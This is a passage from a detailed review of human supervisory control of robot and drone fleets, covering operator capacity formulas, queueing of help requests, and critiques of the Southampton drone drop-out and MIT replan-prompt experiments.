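Control can also pass from the person to the software. In *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, Jiang and Odom (2018) model a robot that chooses at each step whether to follow the operator's command, take over or give control back. If the operator has spent too long searching one spot, for example, the robot moves on to a new area. The robot treats the operator's commands as observations and chooses its own action in response. Jiang and Odom reject a common type of model that computes one joint policy for the whole team, because a person may not carry out her part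 faithfully. Leaving the switching to the operator may mean it seldom happens. Jiang and Odom cite evidence that operators rarely change a robot's level of autonomy, even when a change would improve performance. Similarly, ten people in the experiment by Mercier and colleagues kept steering through the battery warnings despite having good reason to give up control.

### How many robots one person can serve

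A quick check is no use if the operator cannot get to it, and how soon she can depends largely on how many other robots need her. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write it as

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

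Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can serve four others in the meantime, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can serve, is five. If the neglect time halves to 30 seconds, perhaps because the wind picks up, the operator can serve only two others, and the fan-out falls to three.

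Five robots keep this operator busy for all of each 75-second cycle, and in experiments described later, performance suffers at well below that utilisation. When one robot drops out, the other four still take up 60 seconds of each cycle, which leaves 15 for checking the new plan. If the check takes 45 seconds and she keeps serving the other robots on time, she finishes after three cycles, or nearly four minutes, which exceeds both limits from the first example (30 and 150 seconds). If she checks the plan first, the other robots have to wait.

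The basic formula has no term for such waits, so Cummings and Mitchell add one:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

$WT$ is the time a robot waits because the operator is busy with another robot or has not noticed that this one needs her. With 15 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example drops from five to three. The robot also waits while the operator works out what to do about its problem, but in this model that wait counts as part of the interaction time.

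Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences in an experiment to measure these waits. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes that required replanning and one with 13. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was dealing with another drone, 82 seconds when she was working on the waiting drone's problem, and 264 seconds when she had not noticed a problem. Using the measured waits from the busier session in the formula lowered the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator.

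The 36% fall came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. This removed most of her routine work, but she still had to notice when a route needed changing. Another version highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended ways to relieve them. Its users fixated on the recommendations, lost track of the drones, and had long queues of problems late in the session. A planner that keeps suggesting small improvements after a drop-out could distract its operator in the same way.

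Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell measured failure to notice problems indirectly. They counted any time when a drone had a problem and the operator was inactive, which may have included time the operator spent silently working out a solution.

They present the corrected formula as an upper limit and warn against using it to predict an exact number. The formula applies only to identical robots with independent tasks, whereas replanning after a drop-out can change several robots' tasks at once. In earlier simulations they cite, one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, so the right number depends on the aircraft and the mission. Adding robots can even reduce what a team achieves. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which each additional vehicle contributes less, until the team's total output begins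 to fall.

### Requests in a queue

Fan-out is built on average times, and several robots may need the operator at the same moment. The simplest queueing model has one operator who handles requests one at a time, in the order in which they arrive. A request could be a robot that needs help or a replan prompt. If a request takes $s$ seconds on average and a new one arrives every $a$ seconds on average, the mean time from request to resolution is

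$$T = \frac{s}{1 - s/a}$$

If the operator spends 30 seconds on each request and receives one a minute, she is busy half the time, and requests are resolved an average of 60 seconds after they arrive. With one request every 40 seconds, she is busy three quarters of the time, and the average doubles to 120 seconds. With one every 33 seconds, the average rises to 330 seconds.

If the penalty for waiting is 0.5 points a second, even one request a minute is too many, because the average resolution time of 60 seconds is twice the 30-second limit, although a check by itself takes only 30 seconds. If the penalty is 0.1 points a second, the limit is 150 seconds, and average resolution times of 60 and 120 seconds are both within it.

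The formula applies when requests arrive randomly and independently (Poisson arrivals) and handling times vary widely (exponential service times). If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the averages would be 45 and 75 seconds instead of 60 and 120. The model also assumes that the operator notices each request immediately and works at the same speed whatever the backlog. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that the assumptions behind such formulas often fail for teams of people and robots. For example, a robot already waiting for help may not send another request, so a small fleet produces fewer new requests when its operator falls behind.

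### When many robots fail together

The most dangerous assumption is that robots need help independently of one another. Drones that took off together run low on battery at the same time, and a gust or a failed radio mast can disable a whole team. If ten robots request help at the same moment and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last robot waits 270 seconds for the operator, and the average time to resolution, including the wait, is 165 seconds.

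If ten robots ask one operator for help at the same moment, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last robot waits 270 seconds. If this happens once every 100 minutes, the operator is busy only 5% of the time. If the same number of requests came at random moments, the queueing formula would give an average of about 32 seconds from request to completion. A manager who looked only at averages would conclude that one operator was more than enough. A second operator would cut the longest wait to 120 seconds, but avoiding waits altogether would take ten operators, each idle 99.5% of the time. The backlog of robotaxis in San Francisco, described later, is a real example of requests arriving together.

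The decision rule partly solves this problem by having the operator check only some of the requests. At 0.1 points a second, each of the first four checks gains something and the fifth breaks even, so the planner should decide the other five itself immediately. It could also combine all ten losses into one plan with a single prompt, but the operator would then have a much larger plan to check.

### Simulated operators

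Gao and colleagues studied two operators who back each other up. They began with an experiment in which each of 24 pairs searched for disaster victims with 24 simulated robots. In half of the pairs, each person had 12 robots, and in the other half the two shared all 24. Sharing made no significant difference to the number of victims found, but pairs who shared reported a lower workload and spent more than three times as long talking to each other.

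They then built a discrete-event simulation, a program that jumps from one event to the next and keeps track of which requests are waiting. In one test, they made one operator up to six times slower than the other. The slower operator was busy about three times as long as her partner when they had separate robots, but about 1.5 times as long when they shared robots, because the faster partner took over more of the requests. Sharing also evened out the work when most of the victims appeared in front of one half of the robots. It lost its advantage when requests came in evenly and one operator sometimes slacked off.

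A burst of failures would make the difference larger. If all ten failures in the earlier example hit one operator's half of the fleet, the last robot waits 270 seconds while the other operator may be idle. With a shared queue, it waits 120 seconds.

These results depend on operators taking the next request from the shared queue whenever they are free, and being more likely to correct a partner's error when they are talking. In one version, the software suggested moving to another robot after 30 seconds, and Gao and colleagues assumed that operators would comply 70% of the time. The simulation reproduced the team performance in the experiment, but the researchers had set many of its values from the same data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a new experiment would be.

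Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, simulated an operator who takes over a robot in the middle of a mission. Teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 robots did jobs at a nuclear site, such as mapping an area or moving barrels. Robots dropped out to recharge or after too much radiation, and software reassigned failed tasks if there was time. The chance that a robot would fail at a task was

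$$\frac{\text{radiation dose} + \text{task difficulty}}{200}$$

with dose and difficulty each at most 100. In the condition called collaboration, the operator steers a robot through the task it already has, which cuts the difficulty to a third. A robot with a dose of 40 and a task of difficulty 60 would fail 50% of the time alone and 30% of the time with her help. In the condition called intervention, she takes a robot away for another purpose, and its task automatically fails.

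Each run included seven jobs that the robots could complete. With four robots and a central planner, they completed an average of 5.85 without a person, 6.37 with collaboration and 3.85 with intervention. With ten robots, the averages were 6.45, 6.88 and 6.20. Taking a robot away therefore reduced the average by two jobs for the small team and a quarter of a job for the large team, because the large team had spare robots with the right equipment.

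Bolarinwa and colleagues recommend avoiding human intervention where possible. However, their simulation leaves out the benefit of whatever the operator wanted the robot for, so intervention could only look harmful. It also gives collaboration an advantage, because they assumed that the operator's steering always makes a task easier and did not measure by how much. Their simulated operator picks a robot at random, and they acknowledge leaving out her mental load. A real operator would probably choose the robot that seemed to need her most, might steer it badly, and would have little attention left for checking a new plan.

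## The laboratory experiment on drone drop-outs

In the simulations above, researchers had to assume how a person would act after a robot failed. In a 2015 experiment, Ramchurn and colleagues instead observed how people responded when drones dropped out of a search. They tested whether operators recovered better with planning software than when they assigned every drone by hand.

Ramchurn and colleagues recruited 40 people from several university departments, 26 of them computer science undergraduates, and formed 20 random pairs. Each pair completed four searches of up to ten minutes with six simulated drones. In two of the searches, one member of the pair assigned all the drones by hand. In the other two, the max-sum planner suggested the assignments. With each method, the pair first did a search without failures and then one in which three of the six drones dropped out. The researchers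 divided that second search into three periods and removed one drone at a random moment in each.

Ten pairs did the two manual searches first, and the other ten began with the planner. This arrangement, called counterbalancing, keeps practice and tiredness from favouring either method.

### The two screens

Each search had 20 hidden targets, some in two clusters and a few scattered elsewhere. Before launch, the pair received hints of varying reliability, such as a report of many casualties north-east of the base or possibly a few in the south. They then had limited time to agree on a plan using pen and paper.

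The camera operator's screen showed aerial images from Google Maps for each drone's position, with one drone's view enlarged. When a drone flew over a target, a blue icon appeared in its view, and the operator clicked it and picked a description from a list. The icon then changed colour on both screens. Some icons were hard to see against the buildings, but the task was probably easier than finding an injured person in real video.

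The other operator's screen had one mode for editing and one for monitoring. In the editing mode she created point tasks, which sent a drone to a spot on the map, and region tasks, which sent two drones to sweep an area. Region tasks used two drones because people in pilot tests had rarely wanted more. In the manual searches, she then made each assignment by clicking on a drone and a task.

With the planner, the operator could request a complete set of assignments at any time, and the software also produced one after each drop-out. Before ordering the drones to carry out the plan, she could check it, reassign drones and add points to a drone's path. The monitoring mode showed her own paths in a different colour from the planner's, turned a region green once the drones had swept it, and removed a point task when its drone arrived.

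Ramchurn and colleagues explained to participants roughly how the planner worked and warned them that its plans might differ from their own. Each pair then practised by searching for three targets. The results therefore come from beginners who had just heard a warning. People who use such a system every day might watch it less closely.

### Targets, clicks and completed tasks

Ramchurn and colleagues tested most results with an analysis of variance. The F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation that the conditions don't explain, and p is the probability of an F value at least that large if the conditions made no difference. They counted p below 0.05 as significant. The last column of the table covers the interaction, meaning whether the planner's effect differed between searches with and without drop-outs. A dash means they give no figure.

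| Measure | Manual or planner | Drop-outs or none | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | F = 0.223, p = 0.642 | F = 16.6, p < 0.001 | F = 1.7, p = 0.2 |
| Targets found per task created | F = 1.037, p = 0.321 | F = 2.769, p = 0.113 | F = 1.153, p = 0.234 |
| Mouse clicks | F = 33.22, p < 0.01 | – | – |
| Tasks completed | not significant | F = 5.5, p = 0.03 | not significant |
| Workload of the planner operator | not significant | not significant | F = 6.025, p = 0.024 |
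| Turns of talk about the plan | F = 2.04, p = 0.17 | F = 3.262, p = 0.087 | – |
| Turns of talk while labelling together | – | F = 13.49, p = 0.002 | F = 6.194, p = 0.023 |
| Planning time before launch | F = 4.434, p = 0.049 | – | – |

The mission's purpose was to find targets, and the planner made no significant difference to how many the pairs found. Ramchurn and colleagues do not publish the averages, but the F value implies a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. With only 20 pairs, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about half a standard deviation. Drop-outs did affect the number of targets found, as expected with half the cameras gone. Yet Ramchurn and colleagues write in their summary that neither the planner nor the drop-outs had a significant effect on this number, which contradicts their own test of the drop-outs.

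Operators clicked far less with the planner. The difference averaged 32 clicks in the searches with drop-outs and was also significant in those without (t = 4.169, p = 0.001). Much of this difference follows from the design. In the searches with drop-outs, operators assigned a drone by hand 24.5 times on average without the planner and 4.9 times with it. Each assignment takes one click on the drone and another on the task, so 19.6 fewer assignments should save about 39 clicks. Operators seem to have made a few extra clicks for something else, perhaps to create more tasks.

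When no drones failed, participants made an average of 27.4 manual assignments with one method and 5.7 with the other. Ramchurn and colleagues take the difference between the methods (F = 75.3, p < 0.01) as evidence that participants used the planner and did not simply override it. That conclusion about reliance is fair, but the result does not show that participants trusted the planner.

In the searches with drop-outs, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 without it. The difference was significant for point tasks (p = 0.041), but not for region tasks (p = 0.163) or for both kinds together (p = 0.052). With no drop-outs, there was no sign of a difference (p = 0.915). The evidence that the planner improved performance is weak, because only one of the three drop-out comparisons fell below the significance threshold, and it did so narrowly. Ramchurn and colleagues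 also made those comparisons after an analysis of all four searches had found no significant effect of the method and no significant interaction.

The spread of the results is another reason for doubt. The average of 5.9 tasks has a standard deviation of 8.1, compared with 1.8 in the manual searches. Since the number of completed tasks can't be negative, a few pairs must have completed far more than the average. For example, two pairs with 29 or 30 tasks each and eighteen with just over three would give about the same average and spread. A typical pair may therefore have gained very little from the planner.

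The number of completed tasks is also a weak measure of performance, because operators created the tasks themselves and some used them as waypoints to steer a drone along a route. One pair could complete five tasks by placing five points along a street that another pair would search as a single region. A planner that makes small tasks easier to assign would raise the count even if the search did not improve. This would explain how the planner could double the number of tasks completed without a significant effect on the number of targets found.

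### Fewer clicks but more effort

The average NASA-TLX workload scores for the person at the planner screen were:

| | Manual | With planner |
|---|---|---|
| No drop-outs | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Three drop-outs | 31.0 | 29.9 |

In the abstract, Ramchurn and colleagues write that their system led to lower workloads in replanning than manual allocation did. Average workload was lower with the planner when three drones failed, but only by 1.1 points on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, and the paper reports no separate test of this difference. The interaction between allocation method and drone failure was significant. When nothing failed, workload was 6.3 points higher with the planner than with manual allocation, so the planner's effect changed by 7.4 points between the two conditions. Most of that change comes from the planner's high score in the searches where everything worked.

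In the searches without drop-outs, operators clicked less with the planner but reported more workload. They may have been checking the planner's assignments, which takes effort but few clicks. Lack of practice could also explain it, because the search without drop-outs was always the pair's first with the planner and the operator was still learning how it behaved. By the next search she had up to ten minutes of experience, so her workload might have fallen even if no drone had failed. She also had fewer drones to look after as that search went on. Putting the drop-outs in the first search for half of the pairs could have separated these explanations.

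The pairs also spent less time planning before launch when they had the planner, though the difference was only just significant. Drop-outs affected how much they talked while labelling targets together, and the size of the effect depended on the method. Ramchurn and colleagues link more shared labelling to the manual searches in one passage and to the planner in another, and they publish no averages that would show which is correct.

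The researchers conclude that software like the second version may be hard to monitor effectively, because an operator who no longer has to assign every drone can help her partner with the camera pictures, but cannot see the map while she does so. Camera operators also often found their own job boring and turned to help with the planning screen, so they missed targets in the video.

### Watching, correcting and insuring

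In the interviews, participants described the planner quite accurately. They knew that it chose short paths, planned only the next step, ignored their priorities and did not avoid ground they had already searched. Some let it handle the easy assignments and concentrated on the hard ones, as Ramchurn and colleagues had hoped they would.

Participants were less happy with the planner after a drop-out. Some disagreed with the new assignments and questioned whether the planner was useful in that situation. One person watched each new allocation "from the corner of my eye". Another thought the planner was right most of the time but occasionally had to change its plans.

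After operators moved a drone by hand, the planner rearranged the others around that choice. Operators sometimes disliked the new arrangement and moved those drones by hand as well.

Some operators devised their own safeguard against failures. They assigned a pair of drones to any area they considered important, and one participant explained that the second drone was a backup for the first. If either failed, the planner would give its task to the other. This is sensible when a commander cannot predict which drone will fail, but it commits a third of a six-drone fleet to one area and would not help if a gust brought down both drones.

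Participants also wanted to decide in advance what should happen when a drone dropped out. One asked for a way to tell the planner "if this UAV drops out then do this". Such a rule would let the operator work out a response before launch, when a minute's delay matters much less than it does in the middle of a search. But the situation may have changed by the time the drone fails. For example, the drone chosen as a replacement may have a nearly flat battery.

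Ramchurn and colleagues draw two somewhat conflicting recommendations from these comments, but did not test either. They suggest that planners offer a library of plans suited to the situation, like a sports team's playbook, so that operators can choose a kind of plan without editing individual assignments. They also argue that designers shouldn't try to build every priority and contingency into the planner, because operators can combine simple functions into their own tactics, as the people who sent two drones did.

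### Whether the plans waited for approval

The paper is unclear about what happened in the seconds after a drop-out, and how much the experiment shows about human approval depends on this. Ramchurn and colleagues write in their description of the system that people put each new plan into effect. But in their discussion of the interviews, they write that max-sum reallocates drones automatically after a drop-out or a completed task, and that this is why some participants disagreed with it.

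The two descriptions are compatible if "reallocates" means that the software automatically computes and displays a new plan but executes it only when the operator orders it to. The button for executing a plan supports this reading. So does a later article by Ramchurn et al., *A Disaster Response System Based on Human-Agent Collectives* (2016), which describes operators confirming or editing the planner's advice.

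Other details fit better with plans that took effect by themselves. Operators who sent two drones to one area expected the planner to pass a lost drone's task to the other automatically. Ramchurn and colleagues also credit the drones' autonomous planning for the tasks that pairs completed while the operator had left her map to help with the camera. If every new plan had waited for her, some drones should have run out of work while she was away.

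Whether plans waited for the operator's approval matters to anyone applying the results. If they did, the workload and completed tasks reflect the effort and delay of approving plans before execution. If plans took effect at once and the operator could change them afterwards, the experiment tested something closer to a veto. The system logged what operators did, but Ramchurn and colleagues do not publish a list of when each plan appeared and when the operator accepted it, which would show whether plans waited.

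### Tired pairs and an untested claim about trust

In every pair, the searches with drop-outs came straight after searches without them. Ramchurn and colleagues explain that balancing this order as well would have required 80 participants. They expected the order to make little difference, but their results give reason to doubt that.

Ramchurn and colleagues found that the effect of the method on the number of targets depended strongly on which method a pair had used first (F = 18.8, p < 0.001). In a design like this one, such a result usually means that performance changed over the session, and the averages showed that it got worse. They suspect fatigue. The same test for mouse clicks has a printed p value of 0.16, but its F value of 7.01 corresponds to about 0.016, so a zero seems to be missing.

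Because half of the pairs used each method first, growing tiredness should not have favoured the planner or the manual method overall. This ordering does not separate tiredness from the effect of the drop-outs. In the second search, pairs had fewer drones, had lost time replanning, and were also more tired, all of which could have reduced the number of targets they found. The statistical evidence for a decline over the session is about as strong as that for an effect of the drop-outs, so tiredness could explain a sizeable part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since three cameras cover less ground than six.

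Ramchurn and colleagues consider the handover crucial to trust, and they conclude that participants did not always trust the planner's suggestions. They did not measure trust with a questionnaire or any other scale. They rely on what people said in the interviews, but someone who monitors a new plan may trust the planner a good deal and simply be careful.

More importantly, every participant could control the plan in every search. To test whether the handover builds trust, the experiment would have needed a third condition, in which the drones carried out the new plan without participants' approval, and a measure of trust after each search. People might trust such a planner less because they have no say, or more because no approval request would draw their attention to its weak suggestions. The 2015 data don't favour either outcome.

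### Later work at Southampton and Nottingham

The 2016 article by Ramchurn et al. describes the experiment more favourably than the 2015 paper does. It reports that operators with the planner outperformed those without it, and that the planner was particularly useful after drop-outs because people could rebuild a plan rapidly. The 2015 paper supports the claim of better performance for clicks and, less firmly, for completed tasks, but not for targets. It gives no measure of how fast anyone rebuilt a plan. The 2016 article adds that some operators relied too much on the planner. This may well be true, but the 2015 paper does not report how many bad suggestions operators accepted.

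The article is more useful on design. Emergency responders from Rescue Global and other organisations tried out successive prototypes, explained how they would plan a mission and named the features that hindered them. The main challenge was making the planner's suggestions understandable and adjustable. The team also built a tablet screen for the pilot. When the pilot takes over a drone, the commander's camera view marks it as under remote control, so she at least knows why it has stopped following the plan. The 2015 participants had no such explanation when a drone disappeared.

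*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the missing comparison, although its planner directed people instead of drones. Players with phones ran around a university campus to rescue targets from an imaginary radioactive cloud. Each target needed two players with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter to carry fuel. In one trial, the planner sent its assignments straight to the players, and the coordinators at headquarters could only send text messages. In the other, the coordinators requested each plan, could edit it, and had to approve it before the players saw it. Each trial had two half-hour games.

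When the planner sent its assignments directly, players completed 21 out of 51, or 41%. When coordinators approved the assignments first, players completed 28 out of 39, or 72%, but that figure excludes suggestions the coordinators never approved. Including those, players completed 28 of 50 proposed assignments, or 56%. The planner had produced 45 of the 50, and the coordinators had added five by hand. Approval seems to have spared the players some unsuitable orders, but the share of targets rescued was almost the same, at 71.8% without approval and 70% with it.

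Even the comparison of completed assignments is shaky. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the two trials had different participants and that the phone app had improved between them. Their significance test (p = 0.003) also treats the assignments as independent, although they all came from only four games.

Approval helped partly because players often did not follow orders to switch partners or tasks, a problem that drones do not have. In the trial without approval, players followed 91% of the orders that let them stay with their current partner, but only 50% of those that gave them a new partner after a finished task and 22% of those that interrupted a task. A drone's supervisor might still object to redirecting it halfway through a task, and the figures show that people can resist a plan that is efficient in theory because it keeps changing what they are doing.

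The recorded games include a good and a bad use of the coordinator's power. In one, the planner proposed sending two players to a new target because one of them had not pressed "accept" for the current one. The coordinator, who had information that the planner lacked, realised what had happened, ticked a box marked "keep" and requested a new plan that left the pair's assignment unchanged. In another game, a coordinator called the planner's first suggestions stupid and replaced three of the four targets with ones close to the cloud. Two players "died", and only one of the three changed assignments succeeded. The planner's model of the cloud may have been a better guide than the coordinator's judgement.

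Fischer and colleagues also noticed that coordinators sometimes approved plans quickly without discussing them and let through unnecessary changes of partner. Even when a rule requires their approval, how carefully coordinators check a plan can vary a great deal.

The Southampton group has since worked more with swarms, in which one person supervises many drones and gives them fewer individual orders. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), Abioye, Hunt and colleagues tested a form of the feedback that the 2015 paper had called for. The 180 participants each supervised drones that had to deliver 40 parcels, and participants could add or remove drones at a cost. The software estimated when the mission would end with the current number of drones, and what would happen with one more or one fewer. The estimates improved performance without significantly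 increasing workload.

Abioye and colleagues also used a control that would have strengthened the 2015 experiment. They showed some participants random predictions that looked plausible at first, to check whether a benefit came from accurate information or merely from having a number on the screen. The equivalent for reallocation would be a planner that makes believable but poor suggestions. However, they removed unexpected drone losses from their model to spare the participants stress, so their experiment did not test unexpected drop-outs. Their drones still flew back to recharge, but the software could predict that.

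Participants lose drones in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), an online experiment. They have to name the colour of the drone that disappeared and rate their workload after each episode. One part changes the size of the swarm in small steps, and another uses larger jumps to test for a shock effect. This design can measure how well people notice a loss, which the 2015 experiment did not. Participants don't have to judge a new plan.

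The group has also studied what drone operators need in order to trust the aircraft (Parnell, Plant and Ramchurn, *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, 2022). In an experiment that Abioye and colleagues describe, better image data increased operators' trust but not their performance, so studies need to measure the two separately. A project at the University of Southampton aims to adjust a swarm's autonomy using brain signals that appear when the operator perceives a mistake. Higher trust would give the swarm more autonomy, while lower trust would let the operator take over and fly drones by hand. This could backfire if she trusts the swarm too much, because the system would reduce her control when she most needs to check it.

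As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2015 experiment. A useful replication would vary the order of the drop-outs, record how long each plan waits for the operator, and include searches in which the drones carry out the new plan without needing her approval.

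## Experiments on how often and in what order operators are asked to act

In the Southampton experiment, a drop-out was an obvious occasion for the planner to suggest a new plan. A planner can also find a better plan when nothing has failed, for example because a target has moved. If each plan takes only a few seconds to compute, the planner could prompt the operator to review a new one almost continuously. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a series of experiments on how often it should prompt the operator.

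The experiments used a simulation called OPS-USERS, short for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance. "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any kind. One operator supervises several different vehicles that search an area for hidden targets, follow the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes a fleet made up of a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, a boat and an armed drone. The operator identifies each target from an image, answers text messages, marks places to search and approves every weapon launch. Operators have also used the same screens to control small real vehicles.

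The operator approves a list of tasks but can't send a particular vehicle to a particular place. The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves in an auction. Each vehicle picks the tasks that would bring it the highest reward and bids the amount by which each task would improve its plan. Neighbouring vehicles compare bids, the highest bidder keeps the task, and the process repeats until no two vehicles claim the same task. If the operator dislikes where the vehicles are searching, she can add a search task of her own, which forces them to divide the work again.

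A comparison screen shows three plans as coloured shapes: grey for the current plan, green for the planner's latest proposal, and blue for a working copy that the operator can change. Each shape shows how much of the map the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. If the planner left out a task, the operator can drag it into the working copy, and the planner then tries to fit it in. The operator can accept the result, keep changing it or reject it.

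While the operator decides, the vehicles keep following the last plan she approved. They can swap tasks within that plan without her permission, so she approves which tasks the fleet does but not which vehicle does each one.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds between replan prompts. At each prompt, a button turned green and a sound played to signal that the planner had a better plan. The planner could have offered plans more often, but the researchers limited how often it did so to control the operators' workload. Operators could still open the comparison screen whenever they wanted.

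Over 15 minutes, these intervals allow up to 30, 20 and 7 prompts. If the operator needed ten seconds to compare two plans, answering every prompt would take a third of her time at the shortest interval and a twelfth at the longest. Cummings and colleagues found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and so worsen the whole system's performance.

Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that operators who collaborated well with the planner ("Consenters") performed significantly better and had a lower workload. Cummings and colleagues describe operators who ignored the prompts and then replanned rapidly on their own initiative, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

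Participants chose whether to follow the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that following them caused the better results. Those with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner, and they may also have been quicker at everything else. Those with negative attitudes towards drones tended to perform poorly. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that randomly assigned operators either to follow the prompts or to replan when they liked.

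Rapid replanning may also harm the vehicles' work directly. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Clare discusses neglect benevolence, the idea that a group of robots without a central planner may need time to settle before anyone intervenes again. An operator who changes the task list every few seconds might never give the vehicles enough time to adjust to the previous change. The MIT prompt experiments did not test this explanation separately.

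Clare also describes a later experiment with 31 other operators, who each flew two ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45 seconds. The missions had twice as many targets as an earlier experiment, and the vehicles moved five times as fast. Workload was again higher with the shorter interval. This supports the 2010 finding on workload, although comparing 30 and 45 seconds gives little evidence about longer intervals.

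Planners can still benefit from human guidance. Cummings, How and colleagues report that people who guided a decentralised planner on a search-and-track mission improved the system's performance by up to 50%, although the typical gain may be much smaller.

Frequent action is not always harmful. When Clare compared the best and worst of 60 twenty-minute missions on OPS-USERS, the best operators intervened more often than the worst without being busier. They spent less time on each replan and replanned fewer times for each search task they created. Creating a search task gives the planner new information, whereas another look at the comparison screen may add none. The difference could also come from skill, since a fast operator can do more of everything in the same time.

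### When operators choose the interval

At least a third of the operators in the 2010 experiment had ignored the fixed intervals between prompts. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) therefore added a dial that could set the interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each of 29 operators completed three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third. The order varied between operators.

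Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. Only two people never touched it at all.

| Starting interval | Operators who never moved the dial | Average interval during the mission (mean) | Average interval during the mission (median) | Final setting (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 65 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 70 s | 45 s | 45 s |
| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 102 s | 93 s | 68.5 s |

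The starting value significantly affected both the average interval (p < 0.001) and the final setting (p = 0.041). Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, in which the first value shaped what operators considered reasonable. Much of the effect probably arose because twelve operators left the dial at 30 seconds for the whole mission, and the analysis counts 30 seconds as their choice. Some may have liked that interval, while others may have been too busy to think about it. Analyzing only the operators who moved the dial would show whether the starting value also influenced deliberate choices.

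The dial had less influence on what operators did. The starting interval made no significant difference to how often, on average, they opened the comparison screen (p = 0.466), but they differed more from one another after a 120-second start (standard deviation 13 seconds) than after a 30-second start (6.5 seconds). Clare and colleagues write that the chosen interval "aligned closely" with the actual one, but the correlation was only 0.325, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier abstract on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that operators favoured particular intervals whatever the starting interval. This finding fits how often they replanned better than how they set the dial.

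Performance depended on the starting value. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, and those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets (all p < 0.001). The area searched did not differ significantly.

This result is hard to explain. If operators replanned equally often on average whatever the starting interval, too much replanning can't easily account for the poor results at 30 seconds. The repeated sound may have distracted people even when they didn't act on it. The missions also differed, though they were of similar difficulty. If the researchers always paired the same mission with the same starting interval, a slightly harder mission could have produced the difference. The paper does not say how they paired them. Clare and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the average interval people chose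 and any measure of performance, so a designer should not treat 45 seconds as a recommended setting.

The best interval also depends on the mission's priorities. Maere and Clare report that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. In a rescue search, either tracking or quick action might matter more.

Workload did not differ significantly between starting values. On a scale from 1 to 5, operators rated it at 2.83, 2.69 and 2.76 for the 30-, 45- and 120-second starts, and their utilisation was also similar (p = 0.318). In the 2010 experiment, where intervals were fixed, shorter intervals had raised workload, so Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators regulate their own effort. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing two experiments with different training, and no operator in the 2012 experiment had a locked dial. The statistical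 test also treated the 87 missions as if a different person had flown each one. It therefore ignored how each person's workload changed between missions, which made a real difference harder to detect. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that the dial did not improve performance overall.

### Changing what counts as a good plan

About 35% of the participants in the 2010 prompt experiment had found the planner frustrating. One complained that the algorithm "does its own thing most of the time". Changing the interval between prompts would not help if the planner's objectives differed from the operator's, so Clare and colleagues let operators change the objectives the planner used to score its plans.

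The planner had five objectives: covering new ground, doing the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Operators could switch on any combination of these in the checkbox version, but only one at a time in the single-choice version. A third group used the original planner, whose objectives were fixed. An objective had a weight of 1 when on and 0.05 when off, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when off so that the planner would not schedule an attack without permission.

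This made-up example assumes that the planner adds up the weighted values. Plan P tracks 80% of the known targets and covers 20% of the unsearched ground. Plan Q tracks 50% and covers 90%. If only tracking is on, P scores 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.81 and Q scores 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.545, so the planner proposes P. If the operator also switches on covering new ground, P scores 1.0 and Q scores 1.4, so the planner proposes Q. The operator can thus redirect the whole fleet with one click, without correcting any assignment by hand.

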